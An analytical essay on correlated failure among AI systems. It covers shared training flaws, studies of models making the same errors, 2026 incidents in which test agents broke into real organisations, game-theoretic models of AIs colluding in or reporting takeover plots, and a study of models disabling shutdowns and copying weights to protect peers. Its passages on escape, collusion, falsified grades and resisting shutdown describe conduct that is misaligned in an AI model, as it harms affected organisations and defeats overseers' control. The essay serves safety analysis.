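Suppose 1,000 copies of a model are at work, and each has a 1% chance of doing something dangerous on a given day. If their chances are independent, about ten will misbehave that day, and the other 990 could help to catch them. If they all respond to the same trigger, which has a 1% chance of appearing each day, all 1,000 will misbehave on about one day in a hundred, and none will on the other days. The average is ten a day in both cases. The second case is an extreme form of correlated failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a cause. Copies are especially prone to it because whatever training put into the weights is in every copy.

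The agents at OpenAI were somewhere between these extremes. They shared a tendency to turn to forbidden tools when they got stuck, and the impossible tasks triggered it in many of them at once. What each agent found then spread to the rest through the message board.

Shared weights also make copies easier to correct. A developer that retrains a model can replace every copy it runs, and it can change their instructions even sooner. A government has no similar way to change the behaviour of a million human rebels. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for customers.

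A developer can also switch off all the copies it controls. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board suddenly stopped, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. Nobody has established why, but the attack then faded, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. OpenAI did not stop the ExploitGym tests until 20 July, after discovering its agents' probable role. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down every job using that family of research models and locked away the weights. On 25 July it also halted models derived from the one responsible.

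The shutdown missed another version of the research model, which OpenAI found still running on 29 July and stopped. Switching off the copies also did not remove the code and key material they had stored in OpenAI's systems. On 19 July, agents from a different internal model found this material and used it to regain administrator access. In all of these cases, OpenAI could eventually search the computers for traces and stop the jobs. It would have no such control over copies running on somebody else's hardware.

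## Do models from different developers fail in the same way?

Copies of one model share its flaws because they have the same weights. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have different weights, so a flaw in one of them might be absent from the others. In a thought experiment based on this possibility, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new superintelligent system has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it shares those values, but if many systems survive, about a tenth of them will share them.

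One view is that people are safer with a population of AI systems than with one system, even though most of the population is misaligned. The aligned systems can speak up for human interests, and people may find a place in a coalition, as small states do in international politics. The main reservation is that the systems might fight one another for a very long time, with humans as the civilian casualties. If that were likely enough, gambling on one system could be safer.

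The argument relies on the law of large numbers. The aligned share will settle near 10% only if there are many systems and the alignment of each is independent of the others. With five developers, the chance that at least one has an aligned system is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and it would take 22 developers to reach 90%. Running more copies doesn't help, because a copy of a misaligned model is also misaligned. And if every developer used the same training method, which had a 10% chance of working, the chance of getting at least one aligned system would be 10% whether there were one system or a thousand different ones.

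### Five models

If five models each have an independent 50% chance of being misaligned, all five are misaligned in about 3% of cases (0.5⁵), and at least one is misaligned in about 97%.

Now suppose there is a 40% chance that a shared cause, such as a flaw in a method all five developers use, makes all five models misaligned. To keep each model's total risk of misalignment at 50%, its risk without the shared cause must be one in six (0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5). All five models are then misaligned in about 40% of cases, and at least one is misaligned in about 76% of cases (0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − (5/6)⁵) ≈ 0.76).

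With or without the shared cause, an average of 2.5 of the five models are misaligned. Whether the shared cause raises the risk of catastrophe depends on how many misaligned models a catastrophe requires.

| Misaligned models needed for a catastrophe | Probability if failures are independent | Probability with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One or more | 97% | 76% |
| Two or more | 81% | 52% |
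| Three or more | 50% | 42% |
| Four or more | 19% | 40% |
| All five | 3% | 40% |

If one misaligned model is enough to kill everyone, people should prefer correlated failures, because failures that occur together leave more cases in which no model fails. If one aligned model is enough to stop the rest, the shared cause makes a catastrophe about thirteen times as likely. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument is closer to the second case because they count on an aligned minority to protect people, so those who expect safety in numbers have the most reason to worry about shared causes.

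Nobody can put real probabilities into this table. Researchers have instead measured something easier, which is whether different models make the same mistakes.

### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that both get wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options, the models agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third if they were choosing at random among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another set, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

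Models from the same company agreed more often than models from different companies. But more accurate models also agreed more often with one another, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. An old Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although nobody had publicly announced a connection between them. Different brand names may therefore be weak evidence that two models are separate.

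Random guessing is a low bar, because some wrong answers are tempting to everybody. Accuracy also complicates comparisons. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from a measure that corrects for this:

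similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If those two models matched on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues used a version that also distinguishes between different wrong answers and accounts for how confident a model is in each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

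Whether models fail in the same way matters for safety because developers increasingly use one model to check another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others, and the judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own. The effect was weaker but still present after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Using a different developer's model as the overseer may therefore help less than it appears to.

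Some pairs of models are more independent than others. Tieman and Markou compared 38 models on ten benchmarks in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). Because some wrong answers are common across models, they adjusted for how often the other 36 models gave them. They also measured how similar each pair's writing patterns were by compressing the models' answers to unrelated open-ended prompts, since texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. Pairs with the most different patterns had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167, on a scale where zero is chance). Even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would predict.

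Engineers of critical systems have long tried to avoid shared failures by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority result. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tests this approach on programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Majority voting improved results by less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently, and no combination of models beat the best single model. Combining programs from different models still worked better than combining several from the same model.

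The most striking figures come from forecasting, but they are weaker evidence of shared failings than they appear. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Even good, independent forecasters would show some correlation, because they all err in the same direction when something unlikely happens. Some of the outcomes had probably also leaked into the training data. The errors may also be correlated because, as the paper points out, the three companies train on much the same internet text, use human feedback in similar ways and build on the same basic design, the transformer.

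None of these experiments measured misalignment. A wrong answer to a chemistry question isn't evidence of bad goals, and two models that make the same mistake might pursue completely different goals. The results are most useful as evidence about oversight, because a blind spot shared by a model and its overseer is a problem whatever the overseer's goals are. On goals, they show only that separate companies can produce models with much in common, which makes it unwise to assume that the models' goals are independent.

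### Traits that travel in training data

Developers trying to catch up use distillation, which can mean training a model on millions of a leading model's answers. This could also spread the leading model's faults, because the new model can pick up any bad habit visible in those answers. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that some traits also pass between models when nothing in the data appears to mention them. They called this subliminal learning.

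*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to name the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

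Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely required teacher and student to start from the same base model. Without that limit, a follower could pick up dangerous goals from a leader even after inspecting every line of the data. Several later experiments also found this limit. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between Qwen, a Chinese model family, and the American OLMo. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model that had become very good at counting letters passed some of this skill to another copy of the same base model through answers to unrelated questions. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family showed almost no gain, scoring 9.5% compared with 9.3% for a student whose teacher had no special skill.

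Other researchers have found weak transfer between model families. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), two student models were trained on the same million number sequences, generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers. The other student, from Meta's Llama family, named it in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training.

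Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separately varied the models' starting weights, training data, size and design. Some preference passed from teacher to student in every case, so none of these has to match for that to happen. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of the students developed a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points among them. Between two different designs, only 14% did, with a typical gain of 2.5 points among them.

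The preference passed between families much more easily in another of their experiments, where the student learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next token. It passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. A company that copies a rival by buying its answers wouldn't normally see all those probabilities, but it would see ordinary prose. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between families through prose, so experiments with lists of numbers may understate what distillation can pass on.

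Researchers haven't settled how robust the effect is even within one model family. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on, and usually faded when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed from those in training. Tang and colleagues found the effect when training all the weights, but in a far smaller model. Nearly all of this work is about harmless preferences, especially for animals. On present evidence, hidden transfer is a bigger worry for a developer that uses one of its own models to train the next than for one that learns from a competitor's model. For the second developer, visible habits are probably the greater risk.

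### Four developers and one contractor

Models from four leading developers have broken into real organisations' systems during tests. The break-ins became public in the summer of 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed break-ins at three organisations. OpenAI and Meta reported cases in August, and Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May.

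Irregular, an Israeli company with about 45 employees, built the tests in all four cases. The models had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that Irregular called the first three developers' cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but wouldn't say whether it had affected other clients. Google's case became public six weeks later.

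In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) concludes that people mistook one supplier's problem for several separate breakouts. The open connection does explain why so many incidents turned up together, so they can't count as four independent signs that models are getting out of control.

Finding at least one case from each developer is also weak evidence that their models fail in the same way. A model with a 1% chance of attacking a real target in each run with an open connection has a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 300 such runs. A model with a 30% chance would appear on the same list, only sooner. To compare the models' dispositions, we would need to know how many runs each had with an open connection and how often it attacked a real target.

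But the open connection doesn't explain what the models did with it. In The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said his company made the error and the models then made matters worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and an OpenAI model did the same in its test. This may show that the models share a disposition, or only that the test contained a trap that would catch many models.

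Anthropic's three models reacted differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. The model had first noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, then reasoned that it must be in a simulation, partly because the year on the systems was 2026. An unreleased research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

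In July, Anthropic thought this was closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it later changed its mind. Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with stronger hints that the systems were real, and the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's restraint may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness. In August, it found a fourth incident, from January, in another test by the same contractor. A much wider search then found no other cases as serious as these.

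The best way to separate disposition from circumstances is to put different models in the same situation. When Anthropic did this in a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Circumstances alone therefore can't explain the result, and even models from one developer can differ a great deal. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their real-world rate could be lower. Running the same test on models from all four developers would be far more informative than counting their incidents.

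Models have also gone beyond their limits in tests that didn't involve Irregular. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test that OpenAI ran, and they got out through a previously unknown software flaw, not an open connection. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, lists a case in which Kimi K3 exploited a misconfigured test environment to reach outside resources. Together, the incidents make it plausible that models from several developers tend to treat whatever they can reach as permitted when a task is difficult, but they don't show how strong that tendency is in each model.

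They also don't establish where it comes from. Developers commonly reward models for completing tasks, which could teach all of them to be too persistent. Anthropic found biased reasoning in transcripts from this kind of training, but it did not become more frequent as training went on, and the company could not identify a single root cause. More alignment training reduced it. Shared training methods might make models from different developers fail in the same way, but they may also make those models safer if developers all use this remedy.

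Similar training and a contractor's security lapse that affects every model are both shared causes of failure, so the five-model calculation treats them the same way. They require different prevention, however. Cutting the internet connection would have stopped all the break-ins in Irregular's tests, whereas a reckless model would still be reckless in its next task. Developers that want their failures to be independent would therefore have to avoid sharing testers, software and security arrangements as well as training methods. Separate testers would be hard to find, because few specialists can test the strongest models.

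Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring systems would have caught the incidents. Monitors that could block actions as they happened did well. But one that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, the worst of the three incidents Anthropic examined in depth, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. An overseer that doesn't start with a failure can therefore pick it up from another model by believing what that model writes.

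The models in Irregular's tests otherwise behaved little like conspirators in a takeover scenario. Anthropic found that each Claude model worked alone on its assigned exercise, did not try to coordinate with other agents and did not hide what it had done. Several models can be reckless in the same way without sharing a goal that would make them allies.

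## Would rival AI systems restrain each other or combine against people?

Models that share no goal might each protect people from the others. If one system tried to take control, the others would also stand to lose, so they might notice the attempt and help stop it. But AI systems might instead collude, that is, cooperate against the interests of the people they should serve.

The Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, expects a variety of AI systems to reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution, according to *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a blog post responding to the institute's book *Gaming the Future*. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge compares a rogue system to a criminal. Human societies mostly stay safe despite having plenty of criminals, and he thinks a population of AI systems could likewise restrain a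 rogue if attack isn't much easier than defence and enough of the other systems are aligned.

If few or none of the AI systems are aligned, the hope that they will restrain each other depends on four premises: the systems have different goals, each can detect another's attempt to seize power, each gains more by siding with people than with its rival, and people still have something to offer.

### Different goals and opposite goals

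Two AI systems with different goals may still combine against people. Suppose systems A and B each want to control the future, and people can still shut both down. Each system values its own victory at 1 and shutdown at 0. They could defeat people together and then toss a coin for control. If A is indifferent to what B would do with control, losing the toss is worth 0 to A, so the plan is worth 0.5, which is better than shutdown. If A dislikes B's victory as much as it values its own, losing is worth −1, so the plan is worth 0, the same as shutdown, and A has no reason to join.

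Rival AI systems could agree to combine against people unless their goals are nearly opposite. For example, a system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to build factories could divide the world's computers and land between them. Developers can make two AIs opponents in one task by rewarding one for finding faults in the other's work, but this doesn't put them in conflict over any other goals they might have.

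Yudkowsky goes further in points 34 and 35 of *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster. As *Cooperation with and between AGI's* summarises them, many equally powerful systems with different goals would not save humanity, because they could cooperate well enough to function as one. They might treat one another fairly and still rule people as an unchecked government. In the ideal version, the systems read each other's code and adopt a shared goal, such as

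U = w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B

where U_A and U_B measure how well an outcome satisfies each system, and w is the weight that A's goal gets. The weights would give each system at least as much as it could expect from fighting. People couldn't take part on equal terms, because they can't read the code well enough to know what they are signing.

AI systems may also find it hard to verify each other's goals. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* points out that an AI's values probably won't take the form of an explicit formula, and that a system might lie about which code it is running. Nobody has a reliable way to read a present-day model's goals from its weights, and until some system finds one, each would have to rely on the other's promises. According to the post, this degree of cooperation is likely to come only some time after AI reaches roughly human level, but it is unclear how long that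 would take or what people could do with the time.

Bargaining could also help people if the systems are partly aligned. Suppose one system wants to keep humans alive but remove their pleasures, while another wants to give them far more pleasure than they would choose. The systems could compromise by keeping people alive and leaving their pleasures alone, which is better for people than what either system wants. But bargaining only cancels out errors that differ between the systems. If both want to remove people's pleasures, they have nothing to negotiate about. Researchers have found similar errors in models from different developers, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

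### Who would notice?

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, has made the most detailed case that people can prevent collusion. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he argues that people can get trustworthy results from systems they don't trust by organising them much as a large institution organises its staff. Some systems would compete to propose plans, and others would compete to find flaws in them. People would choose a plan, specialised agents would carry out small parts of it, and other systems would monitor the work and report to people.

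Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder, most of which a designer can control.

| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | only a few have to take part | many have to take part |
| Defectors | the plan can work without everyone | one defector can ruin the plan |
| Similarity | the systems share histories and goals | their histories differ and their goals conflict |
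| Communication | any two systems can talk freely | information passes only through a few limited channels |
| Repetition | they meet repeatedly and see what the others do | each makes a single decision and sees little |
| Knowledge | they all know these circumstances | they lack shared knowledge of their situation |

Suppose a plan fails if anyone reports it, and each participant other than the planner has an independent 10% chance of doing so. With two others, the plan stays secret 81% of the time (0.9²). With twenty, it stays secret only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). But if all twenty have the same disposition, so that they all report or none does, it stays secret 90% of the time. Adding systems therefore makes exposure more likely only if their dispositions differ, and the effect is smaller if the planner can exclude those likely to report it.

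Drexler argues that people can build a group of AI systems that resists collusion, but this does not show that rival companies' products will restrain one another without being designed to. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* describes his claim as apparently true and very important. It also says that each of his precautions has a drawback, and that a typical software developer probably wouldn't adopt them unless many people were worried about collusion.

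The agents of 2026 support this doubt. Customers want agents that work for days and use the internet, which is nearly the opposite of making a single decision with little information. Isolation can also fail when a developer intends it. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be separate, but they built a message board and attacked Hugging Face.

In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares question whether a monitor can be smart enough to see through every trick of the systems it watches and still dumb enough that nobody has to worry about it. They say that separately trained models can already send each other secret messages. A near-peer model from another company has a better chance of understanding a rival's plan than a much weaker model does, but it is also about as dangerous as the rival. Yudkowsky and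 Soares think adding more systems, such as a third to watch the monitor, mostly makes the point of failure harder to see.

### Report the plan or join it?

Suppose system A discovers that B is planning a takeover, and B offers it a share of the proceeds. A values complete control at 100 and shutdown at 0. If A reports the plan, people stop B and give A a reward worth R, which includes being allowed to go on running. If A joins, the plan succeeds with probability p and A receives a share s. If it fails, people shut both systems down. A does better by joining if

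p × s × 100 > R

| Chance of success | A's share | Value of joining | Reward for reporting | A's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | half | 5 | 10 | report |
| 50% | half | 25 | 10 | join |
| 50% | one tenth | 5 | 10 | report |
| 50% | half | 25 | 30 | report |
| 90% | half | 45 | 30 | join |

These numbers assume that B keeps its promise. If A thinks B has only a 30% chance of sharing control after winning, joining in the second row is worth 7.5 instead of 25, and A should report. Bargains between rivals can fail this way even when both would gain, because whoever ends up stronger has no reason to keep its promise. In this case, B would have removed the people who might have enforced the agreement.

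People's promises have the same problem. If A thinks it has only a 50% chance of receiving the reward of 30, reporting is worth 15, and A should join the plan in the fourth row after all. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* illustrates the value of a believable promise with the Amish, who can negotiate lower medical fees because doctors trust them not to sue. Doctors trust them because the community reliably expels members who start lawsuits. No comparable institution yet guarantees promises made to an AI system that reports another.

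Plotters must also lose something if they fail. Suppose people let failed plotters carry on as before, which is worth 10 to A. Joining a plan with a 10% chance of success is then worth 14 (0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 10), so A should join even though the plan will probably fail. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein likewise conclude that an AI system that loses nothing by failing will attack another if it sees any chance of winning. They suggest that other systems could punish a failed attacker by refusing to trade with it.

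People could also reward only the first system to report. Each plotter would then worry that another would report first, which would make joining less worthwhile for everybody. Competition authorities use the same method against price-fixing cartels by letting the first company to confess escape a fine.

The threat of shutdown can backfire, however. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models a single AI that earns a reward r at every step and values each later step 1% less than the one before. If people have a 1% chance of shutting it down at each step, cooperating is worth

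r / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50r

Seizing control immediately is worth 99r minus any other losses from doing so, because the AI gives up one step's reward and then faces no risk of shutdown. It therefore gains from seizing control if those other losses are less than about 49r. Without any risk of shutdown, cooperating is worth 100r, so the AI has no such motive.

Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds and leaves the case of several AI systems for later work. But rivals could matter a lot in this example. If a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing, trying to seize control is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than about 51% of the time (50.25/99), even if the attempt itself causes the AI no losses. Rivals could therefore deter attempts without being able to stop all of them. Protection from shutdown might also be the best reward for a system that reports a plot, but if people promised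 it too widely, they would give up their main way of stopping a dangerous system.

### Why rivals might still agree

Some writers expect very capable systems to cooperate without communicating. If two systems reason in the same way, each can predict that the other will make the same choice, so both may choose the plan that benefits them both. Rivals could also ally simply because they can talk to each other more easily than either can talk to people.

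Imagine a small tribe whose land two industrial nations want. The nations hate each other, so the tribe's leaders offer to help one of them trap the other in return for protection. That nation takes the offer seriously, but its diplomats meet their rivals many times before they next meet the tribe. They hint at the offer to win a concession on another matter, and the rivals guess the rest. The trap is now less useful, and the rivals can propose a better deal than the tribe's. The two nations divide the land, though they still hate each other. European powers divided up much of Africa in roughly this way.

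AI systems might be able to exchange thousands of proposals in the time people take to arrange a meeting. In the payoff example, if people offer A a reward of 30 and the plan has a 50% chance of success, B can outbid them by offering A slightly more than 60% of the proceeds. If the chance of success rises to 90%, slightly more than a third is enough. People could announce a fixed reward in advance so that A wouldn't have to wait for them, but B would then have an exact figure to beat.

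More talking doesn't help A trust B, and B would have the most reason to break its most generous promises. Each system should expect the alliance to become dangerous once people can no longer oppose them. One reply to Yudkowsky is therefore that AI systems aren't natural allies against people. A could just as well side with people against B, and it might prefer them as partners because they would be too weak to turn on it later.

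Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope that people would matter in a coalition, but that depends on how evenly matched the AI systems are. Suppose system A has a strength of 50, system B has 48 and people have 5. B and people together have 53, so people can decide which system wins. If A has 80 and B has 20, people's help makes no difference. People therefore have a chance to affect the outcome between near-peer systems that they wouldn't have against one dominant system. They lose that chance if the near-peer systems combine, because in the first example A and B together would have 98 against people's 5.

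### Models that protected other models

All these calculations assume that a system cares only about its own goal. An experiment published in 2026 suggests that some models may protect another AI even without a bargain between them. The researchers, led by the computer scientist Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley, with colleagues there and at UC Santa Cruz, called this behaviour peer preservation.

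*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers placed models in a fictional company called OpenBrain. They gave each model a routine job, such as grading another model's work or managing the server files that held its weights. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The researchers never asked the model to prevent the shutdown. It learned from company documents that the shutdown would happen and how the two models had got on in the past.

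*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* first covered seven models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and three Chinese companies, and a later version added Claude Opus 4.5. All eight protected their peers in some trials. They raised the grades of models that were doing badly, disabled shutdown mechanisms, copied weights to other servers, or behaved correctly only when they thought people were watching. When Gemini 3 Flash had a good history with a peer, it disabled the peer's shutdown in 99.7% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro did all four things, and copied a peer's weights in up to 97% of trials. These rates are among the highest in the study for any model in any situation.

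Claude Haiku 4.5 usually objected openly. It refused tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown, called them unethical, and argued that the peer should have a chance to appeal. An open refusal is a much smaller problem for an overseer than a falsified grade, because the overseer knows the task hasn't been done and can reassign it.

The models protected even peers they had a bad history with, though less strongly. Most also protected themselves more when a peer was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials on average when it had information about a peer, compared with 1% when it did not. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its own shutdown would leave the peer without its partner.

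Song told Kahn that her team did not know why the models did this. The models may have been playing a role, copying patterns from human writing, or overgeneralizing their training against causing harm. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers as also suggesting "something resembling AI solidarity". The team hadn't yet tested whether models would do the same to save a human employee from dismissal. If they would, the result might reflect a general reluctance to harm others rather than a preference for AI over people.

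Prompt wording can also change such results drastically. Google DeepMind found in March 2026 that earlier cases of models scheming to preserve themselves came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of reaching a goal. Without that language, the behaviour almost disappeared. Song said her team's prompts contained no such language. Her team also ran the weight-copying scenario in software that companies use to build real agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still often copied the weights. But the scenario was still invented, and it gave the models a history with the peer, which a company's automatic grader might never have with the models it grades.

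The peers in this experiment faced shutdown but weren't planning a takeover. A model that protects a poor performer might still report a peer that was plotting against people, so the study provides little direct evidence about whether models would ally to gain power. It is stronger evidence against relying on one model to grade or shut down another. It also suggests that rewards for reporting are less dependable. If A valued B's survival at 25, it would turn down a reward of 20 for reporting B even if it expected to gain nothing from B's plan.

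The Hugging Face incident is closer to the situation the checks-and-balances argument depends on, because the agents could have reported one another, though none did. But they did not come from rival developers, and nobody had offered them a reward for reporting. A better test would give models from different developers evidence of a rival model's unauthorised plan and vary the reward for reporting it.

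### What people would have left to offer

Rewards work only while people control something the systems can't take. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city of sociopaths that a few children supposedly govern. The sociopaths begin in warring factions, and the children use a chest of treasure to pay anyone who informs on a plot. This can work until the sociopaths are able to grab the chest.

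Yudkowsky and Soares expect the danger to be greatest when people use misaligned systems to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence. Success would make the children rulers forever and leave the sociopaths with very little, so every faction would have one last chance to act. In the payoff example, A might still get 30 for reporting, but it would now expect far less from doing nothing, so it would search much harder for allies. They conclude that if people can't get one AI to do good work, "adding more AIs is unlikely to help".

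Their story is persuasive about systems that can already take the chest, but less so about the earlier period, when people own the data centres and can decide which systems get more computing power. During that period, a group of systems that people can't trust individually might still do useful work. Drexler wants to use them to build defences that would hold even if somebody later released a dangerous system, and to have AI systems search for weaknesses in those defences through simulated attacks. The difficulty is that the defences have to stop systems more capable than the ones that helped build them. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* gives Drexler's ideas a 50% chance of providing enough time to create something more stable with superintelligent advice.

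Even a good balance might not last. Millidge worries that systems which spend some of their resources on helping people will lose ground to systems that spend everything on growth. Suppose nine-tenths of AI resources belong to helpful systems that grow by 18% in each round of investment, and the rest belongs to selfish systems that grow by 20%. The selfish systems catch up after about 131 rounds, which gives people more than a century to respond if a round takes a year, but two and a half years if it takes a week.

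## What changes when the weights are public?

The bargains described above depend on people being able to shut an AI system down. A developer can shut down a model that runs only on its own servers. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and nobody can stop all the copies.

### A model nobody can recall

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could delete the weights and ask websites to do the same, but people who had already downloaded them could keep using and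 sharing them.

Suppose researchers discover a few months after such a release that the model pursues a hidden goal in unusual situations. The developer can publish a corrected version, but every operator has to install it. Some will never hear about the flaw, and others will keep the old version because their software depends on it. Somebody may also have built a new model on top of the flawed one and released it under another name. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass between many people in several countries, which makes it hard to tell who introduced a fault.

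The developer might not learn of the flaw, because it can't see what most copies are doing. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic could search its own records for similar behaviour by Claude. The developer of an open-weight model has no records of what the model did on other people's computers. An operator who finds a fault can retrain their own copy without waiting for the developer, but the correction doesn't reach anyone else automatically.

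### Removing the safeguards

Some safeguards are separate programs that monitor a model and block dangerous actions. A developer can publish these programs with the weights, but an operator can leave them out to save money or avoid interruptions. Other safeguards are trained into the model, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that basic techniques can remove this tendency cheaply.

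Removing a model's refusals doesn't give it bad goals, but it takes away something that might have stopped the model from acting on any it has. Operators can also make a model less safe by accident. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) brought out harmful behaviour in fairly safe models, even when the new examples were harmless. A careful developer can therefore publish a well-behaved model that becomes less reliable when a customer adapts it for an ordinary task, such as answering questions about insurance.

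Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining, but according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, users can reverse them by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. Unlearning, another approach, is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that unlearning tends to hide the knowledge instead, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods. Even if the knowledge is gone, a user may be able to put it back by including it in a prompt.

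Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data seems to last longer. One team did this for dangerous biology using less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also threw out many harmless documents. Another attempt, on gpt-oss, did not work. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for tendencies such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests. Misalignment is a matter of tendencies, so filtering is least proven against misalignment itself. It could still limit what a misaligned model knows how to do, although it would be hard to remove knowledge of hacking without also removing knowledge of computer security.

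### What a hundred operators add

Suppose 100 organisations run a published model, and each has an independent 1% chance of a serious loss of control in a given year. The chance that at least one of them has such an event is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If each organisation becomes ten times as careful, the chance falls to about 10%. But if the number of organisations also grows tenfold, it returns to 63%.

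By the same arithmetic, an incomplete recall may not help much. With 1,000 operators and a 1% risk each, at least one event is almost certain. If 95% of them switch to a version with no risk, there is still a 39% chance of at least one event among the 50 that keep the old one.

Operators of the same model aren't really independent, since a flaw in the shared weights could make many of them lose control of it at once. Their different tasks and precautions make this less likely.

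One event among 100 operators needn't be a catastrophe, because most of the operators would be small. An organisation that rents eight chips can lose control of only as many copies as eight chips can run. Those copies would face people with much larger data centres and better AI, since open-weight models lag behind the leading ones. Suppose an open-weight model escapes when it is 8 points behind the leading model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the escaped model can't improve itself and the leader gains 14 points a year, the gap will be 22 points after a year.

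Public weights weaken this protection because an escaped agent could download the next open-weight model and use it to continue its work. The gap would then stay near 8 points. The protection also requires the stronger systems to be looking for the escaped one and to be trustworthy enough to use against it. A leading model with the same fault might be a poor defender.

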